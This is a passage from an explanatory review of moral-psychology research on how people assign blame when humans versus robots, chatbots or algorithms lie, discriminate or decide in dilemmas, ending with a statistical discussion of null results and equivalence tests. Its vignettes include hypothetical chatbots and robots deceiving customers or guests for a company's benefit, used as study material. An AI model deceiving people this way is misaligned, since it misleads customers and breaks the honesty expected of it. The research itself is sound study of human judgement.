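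People can even place more blame on others involved when a machine replaces a human. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently? (2024)*, participants placed high blame on others connected with an accident, such as the car company or the victim, when the car was autonomous but not when a human was driving. Sarkadi and colleagues found the opposite for the beneficiaries of deception. One possible reason is that the car company also built the faulty system that drove the car, whereas a company that benefits from a misleading advertisement may have bought its marketing machine from another company.

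Research on real chatbots also suggests that people most often hold the maker responsible. Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users about its misleading answers, and 50% held its designers responsible, 21% ChatGPT itself and 10% the users. This changes when the user is obviously guilty. In one story from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment (2026)*, a user tells an AI to hack bank accounts, and the AI's developer has ignored the results of its own security tests. Participants rated the user as more of a cause of the crime than the developer, though the difference was not statistically significant.

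### Equal blame for the liar but less for the company

An invented example shows how a comparison of liars can miss a difference in how people judge the companies behind them. An electronics shop wants to sell more extended warranties. Its sales assistant tells a customer that the manufacturer's guarantee doesn't cover the battery, knowing that it does. In a second version, the shop's chatbot tells the same lie. Suppose that people divide 100 points of blame in each case like this:

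| | Sales assistant lies | Chatbot lies |
|---|---|---|
| The liar | 40 | 40 |
| The shop | 60 | 40 |
| The chatbot's developer | – | 20 |

A researcher who asked only about the liar would find no difference between a human and a chatbot, since each gets 40 points of blame. But the shop's share falls by a third when it uses a chatbot, because some of the blame goes to the developer.

Suppose the customer should get €1,000 in compensation and everyone pays according to their share of the blame. When the assistant lies, the shop pays €600 and the assistant €400. When the chatbot lies, the shop pays €400 and the developer €200, but the remaining €400 is the chatbot's share, and the chatbot has no money. If the shop has to cover that share, it pays €800 in total, €200 more than for the assistant's lie. If the shop and the developer split it in proportion to their own shares, the shop pays about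 €667. If nobody covers it, the shop pays only €400 and the customer gets only €600. Whether the chatbot saves the shop money therefore depends on who, if anyone, covers the chatbot's share.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim? (2026)* examines how mock jurors divide fault when an AI is involved. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three of them initially assigned 40% of the fault to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user, 15% to the AI and 10% to the victim. They then had to divide the fault again without the AI. Moving the AI's whole share to the company would have raised the company's share to 55%. One of the three instead gave the company 47%, the user 41% and the victim 12%, so more than half of the AI's share went to the user and the victim. The researchers call this "blame leakage". A juror would get almost the same result by scaling up the other three shares in proportion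 until they total 100%, which may seem fair to someone who has no wish to protect the company.

A court can prevent such leakage by holding the company liable for what its machine does. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents (2025)* cites the case of an airline held liable for bad advice its chatbot gave a passenger. Under a rule like that, the shop would owe the customer at least the €800, and perhaps the whole €1,000 if it had to recover the developer's share itself.

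## When the same act is judged differently for humans and machines, and why

Outside deception, people often judge a human and a machine differently for the same act. In some experiments they blame the machine less, as when a robot pollutes the groundwater, and in others they blame it more, as when an AI decides whom a runaway train will hit. Neither a general fondness for machines nor a general distrust of them can explain all of these differences. Researchers have offered several more specific explanations, each with implications for how people judge lies and emotional appeals. The deception experiments can therefore serve as a rough test of these explanations, although nobody designed them to be one.

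### Different rules for machines

People may hold machines to different moral norms. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, reported the first comparison of how people judge permissibility, wrongness and blame for humans and robots. In two online experiments, 316 participants considered a dilemma in which killing one person would save several others. They expected the robot to make this sacrifice more than they expected the human to, and blamed the robot more than the human for not making it. They generally thought the human was allowed to make the sacrifice, but blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing.

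A year later, Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, tested whether the robot's appearance matters. In their story, a repairman, a repair robot or a stationary AI is checking the rails in a coal mine and notices four miners trapped in a train without brakes. If the train stays on course, it will hit a wall and kill all four. If it moves to a side rail, it will slow down and spare them but kill another miner. Drawings showed the robot as either mechanical or humanlike. Participants learned what the agent decided and rated blame on a slider from "none at all" to "the most blame possible".

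| Experiment | Agent | Blame for intervening | Blame for not intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with pictures | Repairman | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First, with pictures | Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, text only | Repairman | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| Third, text only | Robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, with a picture | Repairman | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third, with a picture | Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

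Participants blamed the man much more for killing one person than for letting four die. They blamed the robot about equally for both choices, or slightly more for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical-looking robot makes people think of a rational agent, untroubled by guilt or reputation, and that people more readily accept the sacrifice from such an agent.

The pattern is fragile, though. In the first experiment, it disappeared when participants read that the agent decided to "direct the train toward the single miner" rather than to switch it onto the side rail. The second and largest experiment, with 941 participants, did not reproduce it. In the third, the published p-value for the text-only comparison is .031, which matches a one-sided test; the usual two-sided test would give about .06. The comparison with pictures gave .08. Participants blamed the humanlike robot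 and the AI much as they blamed the repairman, but when Malle and Scheutz compared the two robots directly in the first experiment, the difference was not significant (p = .11). The pattern was not significant for judgements of wrongness in any of the three experiments.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, had 195 undergraduates read about a railway worker or an AI program that either switched a runaway trolley towards one person to save five or did nothing. On a 100-point scale, the students gave the AI an average of 44 points of blame and the worker 32 (p = .001). The AI got more blame than the worker both for switching the trolley and for doing nothing. An expectation that machines should sacrifice the one would explain only the extra blame for doing nothing.

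Zhang and colleagues conclude that people dislike having an AI make such a decision at all. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports the same aversion for moral decisions about driving, law, medicine and war. This is also a norm, but it concerns who may decide.

In a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, with 194 undergraduates, the agent had to decide whether to push someone off a footbridge. Every judgement depended heavily on whether the agent pushed, but none depended on whether it was human or an AI (p = .935 for blame). A third experiment, in which 236 undergraduates read both dilemmas, only partly reproduced these results. In the trolley case, the extra blame given to the AI shrank from 12 points to under 4, although participants still found its behaviour less permissible than the human worker's (50 against 59, p = .010).

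Zhang and colleagues suggest that the push arouses strong emotion and fixes attention on the act, while the switch leaves people calm enough to think about who is deciding. They acknowledge that they didn't test this explanation. It also fits poorly with the responses of the Italian students who heard the voice on the intercom, since they judged the machine no more harshly than the human in the switch version.

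In the experiments in Malle's 2021 review, people blamed humans and machines differently but held largely the same views about what each *should* do. This further weakens the idea that people apply different norms to the two.

How people should be expected to judge a machine's lie depends on which norm they apply. If they want machines to save as many lives as possible, they should accept a life-saving lie more readily from a machine than from a human, but the footbridge study found no significant difference of this kind. If they want machines above all to be accurate, they should accept lies less readily from machines. Some participants in the survey by Cruz and colleagues did, writing that a robot must always tell the truth. People who think machines should stick to the facts should also object more to appeals to pride and guilt when a machine makes them, yet the Italian students ranked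 the four messages the same way for human and machine persuaders.

An explanation that can predict either leniency or harshness is hard to test using only people's judgments of lies. Researchers would first need to find out what people expect. For example, they could ask one group what a human or robot receptionist ought to tell a guest who asks for the manager, then have a second group judge the receptionist's lie.

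### The motives people suspect

When a loan officer gives lower ratings to applicants with foreign-sounding names, people naturally suspect prejudice. An algorithm that does the same may have picked up the pattern from old data, and few people would say it hates anyone. If moral anger depends on the motive people suspect, they should be less angry at the algorithm than at the loan officer.

*People less outraged by gender discrimination caused by algorithms* (2022) reports eight experiments on hiring, with more than 3,900 participants in the United States, Canada and Norway. Participants felt less moral outrage when an algorithm caused gender discrimination than when a human did. Bigman and colleagues call this difference the "algorithmic outrage deficit".

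Forstmann and Sonder tested the same idea with bank loans, as Dolan (2026) describes in *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer*. Their 310 participants, mostly university students in Switzerland, each read two stories about a bank that rates loan applications from one to five stars before specialists see them. A bank employee assigns the stars in one story, and an AI assigns them in the other. In both, an external audit finds that applicants with foreign-sounding names get fewer stars than equally qualified applicants with domestic-sounding names. Participants then rated their anger, outrage and disgust.

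Participants felt less outrage at the biased AI than at the biased employee. Half of them also read an explanation of the bias. In the AI's case, the software had learned from decades of lending data, from a time when people with migration backgrounds earned less and lenders thought them less creditworthy. Participants who read this were less outraged by the AI than those who got no explanation. That makes sense if anger depends on motive, because the explanation attributes the bias to past inequality rather than to someone's ill intent. But each participant judged both the employee and the AI, and comparing the two may have encouraged different answers.

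Xu, Yu and Peng (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination*, instead found that people were less keen to punish an algorithm than a human for discriminating because they thought the algorithm had less free will. The two explanations are close but not identical. An employee whose manager orders him to discriminate has much less freedom than one who acts alone, even if both are prejudiced.

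People can also be just as angry at a machine without suspecting it of malice. Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, describes experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who tended to get as angry at an algorithm that treated people unfairly as at a human who did so. These results may differ from those of the loan and hiring studies because those studies asked about discrimination, where prejudice is central to what people find objectionable, while an unfair division of money is unfair whatever the motive.

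People who see no malice in a machine may see no kindness in it either. If the motive explanation is right, they should judge a machine's selfish lies more leniently than a human's, but its kind lies more harshly.

The results for kind lies give this some support. In the pilot study by Rosero and colleagues, participants were more inclined to call the kind lie to Maria deceptive when a robot told it. Cruz and colleagues' participants also tended to accept well-meant deception more readily from a human, although that comparison lacked random assignment. There is much less evidence about selfish lies. Participants in the study by Sarkadi and colleagues found workplace deception about as permissible from an AI as from a human, but they read stories that made clear whom the deception served, so they had little need to guess the motive. A better test would use a false claim with an unclear motive,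 such as a salesperson saying that only one sofa is left, which might come from greed or from a mistake about the stock.

People may find an emotional appeal more acceptable from a machine than from a human. A stationmaster who threatens Alex with lifelong guilt may seem cruel, but people may assume that somebody programmed a surveillance system to talk that way. The Italian students seemed to accept the appeal to guilt more often from the machine, but the study found no significant interaction between persuader and message.

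### Whether people judge machines by results

Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) claim in *How Humans Judge Machines* that people judge humans more by their intentions and machines more by the outcome. In a hypothetical case, people may feel some sympathy for a nurse who gives the wrong dose despite doing her best, but they would just consider a dispensing machine that made the same error a bad machine.

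If the claim is right, changing only the outcome should shift judgements of the machine more than judgements of the human, while changing only the agent's state of mind should shift judgements of the human more.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) varied the agent, its knowledge and the outcome in one experiment. Jarvis looks after a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot "who can take his own decisions", and either knows about the side effect or doesn't. The season is then either dry, and many people suffer serious harm to their health, or rainy, and the fertilizer washes out and nobody is hurt. Of the 614 people recruited, 513 remained after exclusions, and each had read one of the twelve versions.

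Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered far more than any other factor. It accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame not explained by the other factors (partial eta squared = .219), compared with 0.2% for the outcome (.002). Knowledge also had by far the largest effect on judgements of wrongness, while agent type had no significant effect on them (p = .758). Participants blamed the robot less than the other two agents overall, but this effect was small (.038). The interaction between knowledge and agent type narrowly missed significance (p = .058), so knowing about the pollution may have raised blame by somewhat different amounts for the three agents.

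Participants blamed the robot *less* when people fell ill than when nobody did. The difference was significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) but not when it didn't (p = .078). When the employee or the firm hadn't known about the pollution, participants blamed them more if people fell ill, as expected from earlier research.

Stuart and Kneer call the robot's result the "inverse outcome effect". They favor the explanation that when somebody gets hurt, participants look past the robot for a human who is really responsible, but when luck prevents harm, they can blame the robot freely. If so, the outcome still matters, but the additional blame goes to someone the questionnaire didn't mention. The effect needs replication, because each of the twelve versions had only about 43 people and the p-values are fairly close to .05.

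Kneer's hotel study also tests Hidalgo's claim. If the claim is right, the robot should have benefited more than the man when Ken's lie turned out to be true, but both benefited about equally. The test isn't very demanding, because the guest loses little either way. The outcome could matter more if the lie were about a medicine and happened to turn out harmless.

The evidence for the claim is stronger for honest errors. In the airport study from the University of Graz, people excused a human's well-founded wrong answer but not a chatbot's. PsyPost's *The psychology behind our anxiety toward black box algorithms* mentions that people often forgive human mistakes more readily than machine mistakes, especially if someone has promoted the machine as objective. Perhaps people judge a machine by its results when they think of it as a tool, and by what it knew when a story presents it as an agent.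 Kneer's robot and Stuart and Kneer's Jarvis both make their own decisions, so they count as agents.

For an emotional appeal, the relevant outcome would be what happens to the listener. If a chatbot's plea led somebody to donate to a good cause, people might excuse it more readily than the same plea from a human fundraiser. If the donor then could not pay the rent, they might condemn the chatbot more than the human. Nobody appears to have varied this outcome while comparing human and machine persuaders.

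### How much of a mind the machine seems to have

A machine can hardly have a bad motive without something like a mind. Psychologists commonly divide perceived minds into agency (the capacity to think, plan and act intentionally) and experience (the capacity to feel things such as pain and pleasure). *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites a 2007 study by Gray and colleagues in which people saw humans as high in both, and machines as middling in agency and low in experience. If people blame an agent for what they think it knew and wanted, they should blame a machine less when it seems to have less of a mind.

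Some of the best evidence comes from studies that keep the agent a machine but make it seem more human. Joo did this by giving an AI humanlike traits in experiments on perceived mind and blame. Xu and colleagues found that people wanted to punish an algorithm more for discriminating when it was more humanlike. People more inclined to see human qualities in nonhuman things also wanted to punish it more. *When your boss is a robot* (2022) reports that workers given negative feedback by a robot supervisor retaliated more if the robot seemed more human. People who only watched a supervisor give such feedback responded the same way.

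Stuart and Kneer tested the idea more directly by asking participants what Jarvis knew and wanted, as well as how much blame Jarvis deserved. Participants ascribed knowledge and desire to the robot, the employee and the firm to about the same degree, although Stuart and Kneer had expected them to be less willing to ascribe knowledge to the firm than to the employee, and least willing to ascribe it to the robot. Participants mostly accepted that the robot knew what the story said it knew.

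The one exception was the version in which Jarvis knew about the pollution and people fell ill. Participants were less sure that the robot had known than that the employee had (p = .027), although both stories contained the sentence "Jarvis knows this". They also blamed the robot less. Stuart and Kneer think participants blamed the robot less because they were less sure it knew. The cause could also run the other way, since people who have already decided that some human must be to blame might play down the robot's knowledge to justify letting it off.

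Average blame ratings can also mislead because some participants reject the idea of blaming an artificial agent. In the three experiments by Malle and Scheutz, between 23% and 36% of participants did so, and in the first experiment these people often set the blame slider to zero. Participants in that experiment who saw a single picture blamed the mechanical robot less than the repairman on average (28 against 39, p = .054). The difference disappeared once Malle and Scheutz excluded the people who had rejected the robot as a target of blame. The apparent mild leniency may therefore come from participants who refused to answer the question, while the rest blamed the robot about as much as they would a human.

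Bigman and Gray found that people object to machines making moral decisions partly because they think machines lack a complete mind. The same belief can also make people less willing to blame a machine afterwards. A study that measured only acceptability and one that measured only blame could therefore both be right, yet reach opposite conclusions about whether people judge humans or machines more harshly.

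Lying mainly requires agency, since a liar has to believe one thing and want the listener to believe another. If a story states what the machine knows, people will probably judge its lie much like a human's, as they did in the hotel study. If they have to work out what it knows, more of them will probably doubt that it lied. The children in Peretti and colleagues' study had to work this out, and they were reluctant to call the robot a liar.

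If this explanation is right, people who think machines feel nothing should treat a human and a machine differently when the speaker expresses its own feelings, but not when it appeals to the listener's. A persuader needs only some understanding of how guilt works to make Alex feel guilty, so a machine with agency but no feelings could do it as well as a stationmaster. But a speaker can't sincerely say "I need you" without being able to need someone. The experiments on empathy by Rubin and colleagues fit this prediction, although the researchers didn't ask participants whether an AI was *wrong* to send replies expressing empathy.

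### Paying to punish an algorithm

Whether a human or a machine performs the act may also often make little difference. According to the media equation, associated with the communication researchers Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, people respond to machines socially even when they know the machines aren't human. Guerini and colleagues also raised the other possibility, that people judge the act more than whoever performs it.

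Both ideas predict similar judgements for humans and machines, but for different reasons. Someone who responds to a chatbot as if to a person will care about what it knew and whether it seems sorry, while someone who judges only the act will not. The evidence on blame favours the media equation, because Jarvis's knowledge greatly changed blame for the employee, the firm and the robot. Meier and colleagues also found that breaking a norm raised blame by about the same amount for humans and machines. This reasoning doesn't carry over to acceptability, because people can decide whether a lie is acceptable without thinking much about who tells it.

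*Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026) reports a pilot study and four main studies on what people do when a machine treats them or others badly, and how they feel afterwards. As Dolan explains in the article on revenge, participants gave up some of their own money to punish an unfair algorithm, and did so as often as they punished an unfair human. This is stronger evidence than a rating on a slider, because a participant who is only playing along with a story has no reason to spend money.

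In the first main study, however, people who had punished a machine felt less strongly that justice had been done than people who had punished a human. The next two studies reproduced only some of these findings. When the machine responded to the punishment by sounding hurt or promising to make fairer offers, people could feel more strongly that justice had been done. This suggests that people punish machines from the same impulse as they punish humans, but find it less satisfying because the machine neither suffers nor learns its lesson. Eng and Yam tested both possible reasons in their fourth study by treating punishment as retribution and as a way of communicating with the wrongdoer.

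People may punish a human and a machine equally without seeing the two punishments as equivalent. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) noted that researchers had hardly studied how the public expects AI to be punished, despite growing evidence that people are willing to blame it.

By contrast, *Fairness is based on quality not just quantity* found that participants rejected an equal but inconvenient split more often when it came from a human than from a computer. The negotiation partner might offer them 200 five-cent coins, which are a great nuisance to carry, and keep five two-dollar coins. The difference suggests that participants rejected such offers partly to punish the partner, though some still rejected the computer's offer. The insult is slight and lies almost entirely in the partner's attitude. People may therefore have little to resent when the partner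 is a computer, whereas an offer that leaves them with less money is a grievance whoever makes it.

Results may also depend on who loses money when a participant punishes a machine. *Social preferences toward humans and machines* notes that more than 160 studies of how people cooperate with machines differ drastically in what they do with the machine's earnings and what they tell participants about them. In the paper's own experiment with 1,198 people, participants showed stronger social preferences and more reciprocity towards a machine when they knew that a human would receive its earnings. People who pay to punish an algorithm may therefore be thinking of its owner.

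People may also be less likely to see a machine as an individual. In experiments by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis on moral spillover, one assistant's immoral behaviour lowered people's opinion of other assistants of the same kind. When the researchers named the wrongdoer and described it only as an AI or a human, the effect remained for AIs but not for humans. If this holds for lies, a chatbot that deceives a customer could damage the reputation of chatbots in general, even though people blame it no more than they would a dishonest shop assistant.

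The media equation and the focus on the act both predict little or no difference in how people judge humans and machines, for lies as well as emotional appeals. Most of the deception experiments that asked about blame or acceptability fit this prediction. The political study by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch fits it less well, because people found contact by a chatbot clearly less acceptable than contact by a human.

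### Comparing the explanations with the deception studies

Several of these explanations could be true at once, because they concern different judgements and situations, and a combination of them fits the deception studies best. People mostly judge a machine as they would a human when a story states what the machine knows and whom the deception serves. If they have to guess these things, they are more likely to judge the two differently, and either may be judged more harshly. For lies, the least supported explanation is that people judge machines by results.

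| Explanation | Prediction for deception | What the deception studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Different norms | More acceptance of a machine's life-saving lies, or less acceptance of all its lies if people expect accuracy; more objection to its emotional appeals | Guerini and colleagues found no significant difference for lies or appeals; some of Cruz and colleagues' participants wrote that robots must always tell the truth |
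| Suspected motives | Leniency towards a machine's selfish lies and harsh appeals, but less credit for its kind lies | Rosero and colleagues' pilot fits for a kind lie; Sarkadi and colleagues found no difference in permissibility when the stories said whom the deception served |
| Intentions for humans, outcomes for machines | A lie that turns out to be true lowers blame more for a machine; the success or harm of an appeal matters more for a machine | Kneer found about the same drop in blame for both; nobody appears to have tested appeals |
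| Mind attribution | Similar judgements of lies if the story states what the machine knows, and more doubt that it lied if not; larger differences for emotional displays than for appeals | Kneer's adults mostly judged both alike, while Peretti and colleagues' children hesitated to call a robot a liar; Rubin and colleagues found a difference for displays, but in perceived empathy |
| Media equation, or a focus on the act | Little or no difference for lies or appeals | Kneer found none in blame, and Guerini and colleagues and Sarkadi and colleagues found none in acceptability; Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found chatbots less acceptable for political contact |

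## What a finding of no difference can and cannot show

Most comparisons of deception by humans and machines have found no statistically significant difference in how people judge them. Guerini and colleagues found none in the acceptability of persuasive messages, and Kneer found none in blame. Such a result can mean that people judge humans and machines alike. It can also mean that the study was too small to detect a difference, or that participants hardly noticed which agent they were judging.

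### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

The p-value in a significance test is the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05. A higher value means that chance could fairly easily have produced the gap, but it doesn't show that there is no real difference.

A non-significant result does not by itself show that there is no effect, but psychologists often write as though it does. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles that discuss a non-significant finding interpret it as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly consider that the effect may exist but have gone undetected. They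 coded strictly, counting even a claim that two groups were "similar" as an interpretation of no effect.

In the footbridge paper, Guerini and colleagues also move from finding no evidence of a difference to assuming there is none. They correctly write in the results that there is "no evidence" that the type of persuader affected acceptability, but in the discussion they explain "the absence of differences". Kneer likewise concludes that people blame the robot "to the same degree as a human".

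Even a very high p-value does little to show that there is no difference. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, describes a computer simulation that ran the same experiment repeatedly, with a real effect that each run had a 50% chance of detecting. One run gave a p-value of .028 and the next gave .817, although only the random sample had changed.

### How to tell what a null result rules out

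A confidence interval gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. The usual 95% interval is

observed difference ± 1.96 × standard error,

where the standard error measures how much the observed difference would typically vary from sample to sample. If researchers calculated such an interval in every study, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

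Intervals help readers avoid the common mistake of treating a significant result and a non-significant one as contradictory. In their first trolley experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that students rated an AI's behaviour as less moral than a human's (53 points against 62, p = .033), but they found no significant difference in wrongness (p = .268). Converted from the published F statistics, the gaps are about 0.31 standard deviations for morality and 0.16 for wrongness, and the interval for wrongness extends to about 0.44. The wrongness gap could easily be as large as the morality gap, so these results do not show that agent type affects judgements of morality but not of wrongness.

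Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if the true difference has a particular size. Researchers should calculate it before they collect data, because power calculated from the observed difference only repeats the information in the p-value. A study with two equal groups and the usual significance threshold has 80% power when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors.

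No sample can show that a difference is exactly zero. As Murphy and colleagues recall, the statistician John Tukey thought that the effects of any two things always differ "for some decimal place". So researchers have to decide on the smallest difference that would matter. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with lower back pain, for whom the smallest important difference is 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, the point at which they say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal". Researchers could set a similar threshold for blame. They could ask people to rate pairs of liars and say whether one was slightly more to blame, then find the typical gap in ratings at which people begin to say yes.

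Once researchers have chosen that smallest difference, they can use an equivalence test to check whether the true difference is smaller. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common version, the two one-sided tests procedure. The chosen value, Δ, sets a lower bound of −Δ and an upper bound of +Δ. One test tries to reject the possibility that the true difference is at or below the lower bound, and the other tries to reject the possibility that it is at or above the upper bound:

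t(lower) = (observed difference + Δ) / standard error
t(upper) = (observed difference − Δ) / standard error

If both tests are significant, researchers can treat the two groups as equivalent for practical purposes. At the usual threshold of .05, both tests are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval, which uses 1.645 instead of 1.96, lies entirely between the bounds.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, point out that a difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. In a very large sample, a gap in blame could be real but too small to matter. If a gap is not statistically significant and also fails the equivalence test, the result is inconclusive.

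The result of an equivalence test depends on its bounds, and there is no universal rule for choosing them. When theory gives no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the researchers have the resources to detect. With 100 people per group, that gives bounds of about 0.41 standard deviations either way. This is practical, but under those bounds the gap between human and chatbot campaigners in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's political study, a little under 0.4, would count as too small to matter.

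A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

B = probability of the data if there is a difference / probability of the data if there is none.

A Bayes factor of 3 means that the data are three times as likely if there is a difference as if there is none, and a Bayes factor of 1/3 means the reverse. Dienes follows a convention that treats anything between these values as weak evidence. To calculate a Bayes factor, researchers must specify how large the difference would probably be if it existed, and the result depends on what they specify.

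The p-value alone can't replace these tools. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* recalculated 43 null results from one year of a leading medical journal. All favoured the hypothesis of no effect, but by factors ranging from 2.42 to 560.9. The p-values did not predict which results were strong, though sample size did to some extent.

### The voice on the intercom

In the footbridge study, participants accepted 40% of one persuader's messages and 45% of the other's. Guerini and colleagues don't give a standard error for this gap, so estimating one requires two assumptions. The first is that about 62 of the 124 students heard each persuader. This must be close to the actual split, because groups of 61 and 63 could produce every percentage in the published table.

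The second assumption is that the students' individual acceptance rates, each based on twelve messages, have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The standard deviation would be about 14 points if the students had answered each question independently, with no general leaning towards yes or no, and about 50 if each student had given the same answer all twelve times. The students did have general leanings, but far from absolute ones, so 25 is a reasonable guess.

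The standard error is then

0.25 × √(1/62 + 1/62) ≈ 0.045,

and the 95% interval is 0.05 ± 0.088, or from about −4 to +14 percentage points. If the first column in the published table is the human, people could be 4 points less willing to accept the machine's messages or 14 points more willing. Other assumptions about the spread don't change the picture much:

| Assumed standard deviation | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap | True gap needed for 80% power |
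|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3.6 points | −2 to +12 points | 10 points |
| 25 points | 4.5 points | −4 to +14 points | 13 points |
| 30 points | 5.4 points | −6 to +16 points | 15 points |

On the middle assumption, the study had a 60% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points and only a 20% chance of detecting one of 5. Its result would fail an equivalence test with bounds of 10 points, because the 90% interval extends to about 12. If a true gap would typically be around 10 points in either direction, the Bayes factor is about 1.5 in favor of no difference, which is very weak evidence.

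The study does count against a large general preference for either persuader, because a gap of 20 points, like the one between the plain argument and the appeal to pride, would almost certainly have shown up. To show that any difference is smaller than 5 points, researchers would need about 430 people per group, roughly seven times as many as took part.

### One large gap among twelve

The margin of error is larger for a single message in a single dilemma, because each student gave only one yes-or-no answer to it. When about half of the students say yes, the margin is

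1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 2/62) ≈ 0.18,

or 18 points either way. The biggest gap in the table is for the appeal to guilt in the catastrophe, which 21% accepted from one persuader and 38% from the other. On its own, this 17-point gap would be statistically significant, with a p-value of about .04.

However, the table contains twelve such comparisons. If agent type made no difference to any of them, and if the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower because the same students answered all twelve questions, but one significant difference is still close to what we would expect by chance. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about .004, and the p-value for guilt is well above that.

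Dismissing the result would still be a mistake. The correction reduces false alarms but makes real differences harder to find. If the true gap were 17 points, a study of this size would pass the stricter threshold less than a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 33 points, so the data fit a trivial difference and a very large one about equally well. The same persuader also did better with the appeal to guilt in the other two dilemmas, by 7 and 4 points. If that persuader was the machine, this fits the idea that people suspect worse motives in humans.

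A new experiment that tested only this comparison, chosen in advance, would avoid the problem of multiple tests. About 110 people per group would give 80% power if the true gap is 17 points. But chance probably inflated the largest of twelve gaps, so planning for a gap of 10 points would be wiser, and that takes about 330 people per group.

### The blame for Ken's lie

Kneer's null result for blame is more informative. The published F statistic for agent type is 0.277, from 333 participants. If the man and the robot had equal numbers of judges, the difference in standard deviations is approximately

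d = 2 × √(0.277/333) ≈ 0.06,

with a standard error of about 2/√333, or 0.11. F has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the man or the robot got slightly more blame. In whichever direction the gap went, the 90% interval runs from about −0.12 to +0.24.

The table shows whether the result passes equivalence tests with different bounds. The last column gives Lakens's figures for how many people per group a study needs for an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. Kneer's study had about 167 per group.

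| Bounds (standard deviations) | p-value | Equivalent? | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | .35 | No | 1,713 |
| ±0.2 | .10 | No | 429 |
| ±0.3 | .01 | Yes | 191 |
| ±0.5 | below .001 | Yes | 70 |

The blame people assign to a robot receptionist and to a human one may differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, but probably not by as much as three tenths. If the blame ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, those differences would be 0.3 and 0.45 points. A difference of 0.3 points would hardly change how a hotel handles complaints, but it would still disprove a theory that agent type makes no difference at all.

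Nobody set these bounds before Kneer collected the data, which weakens the test. A researcher who chooses between 0.2 and 0.3 after seeing the result can pick whichever bound gives the conclusion they want.

The Bayes factor also depends on the size of the difference expected, and it favours equal blame only slightly. If differences of about 0.4 standard deviations are typical when agent type matters, as in the political study, the data are 3.3 times as likely under no difference as under a difference. If typical differences are closer to 0.2, the ratio falls to 1.9.

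Sarkadi and colleagues' finding of no difference in permissibility is among the most precise null results on deception. It would easily pass an equivalence test with bounds of half a point on the ten-point scale, but passing wouldn't remove the doubts about inattentive participants.

### Answers bunched at the top of the scale

When Ken's claim was false, 92% of participants said that the man lied and 92% said that the robot did. The 95% interval for the difference is fairly narrow, about 8 percentage points either way, but so many people said yes that the groups had little room to differ. Kneer's regression coefficient compares the groups by odds, the ratio of one answer to the other. The odds of a participant denying that the man lied could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3 times the odds of one denying that the robot lied. The yes-or-no question could also have hidden some hesitation about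 the robot.

When the claim was accidentally true, the figures had more room to differ, and they were 75% and 64%. The interval for that gap runs from about −4 to +26 points, so it doesn't establish a difference, but it also gives little reason to expect the match at 92% to hold in less obvious cases.

Coleman and Kay's seven-point lie score would help reveal a ceiling effect. Researchers could use it to score both the man and the robot in stories that range from obvious lies to doubtful ones. If the scores differ only in the middle of the range, a ceiling effect was masking the difference.

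### Bad for a machine

People who see only one agent may judge it against others of its kind. A 1999 experiment seemed to show how such standards can shift, but *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) showed that its result came from the response scale. In the 1999 experiment, one group rated how large the number 9 is on a scale from 1 to 10, another group rated 221, and 9 got the higher average. More than half of the people who rated 9 on that scale answered "9". With an unnumbered slider, 221 got the higher average rating.

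The researchers then found better examples. On the slider, scored from 1 to 10, one group gave −2 an average rating of 2.37 and another gave 2 an average rating of 1.58. Presumably nobody believes −2 is larger than 2, but someone rating −2 has to think of negative numbers, and −2 is not especially small among those. People also rated 9 as larger than 009, perhaps because the zeros made them think of three-digit numbers.

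If participants judge robots and humans by different standards in this way, they could give both the same blame ratings even if they thought, on reflection, that the man deserved more blame. A larger sample would make the ratings more precise but would not correct this problem.

Researchers could test for this by asking both groups whether Ken is more or less to blame than the same third party, such as a human receptionist who deliberately overcharges a guest by £5. If the man and the robot get equal ratings on the ordinary scale but not in this comparison, the ordinary scale did not detect a real difference.

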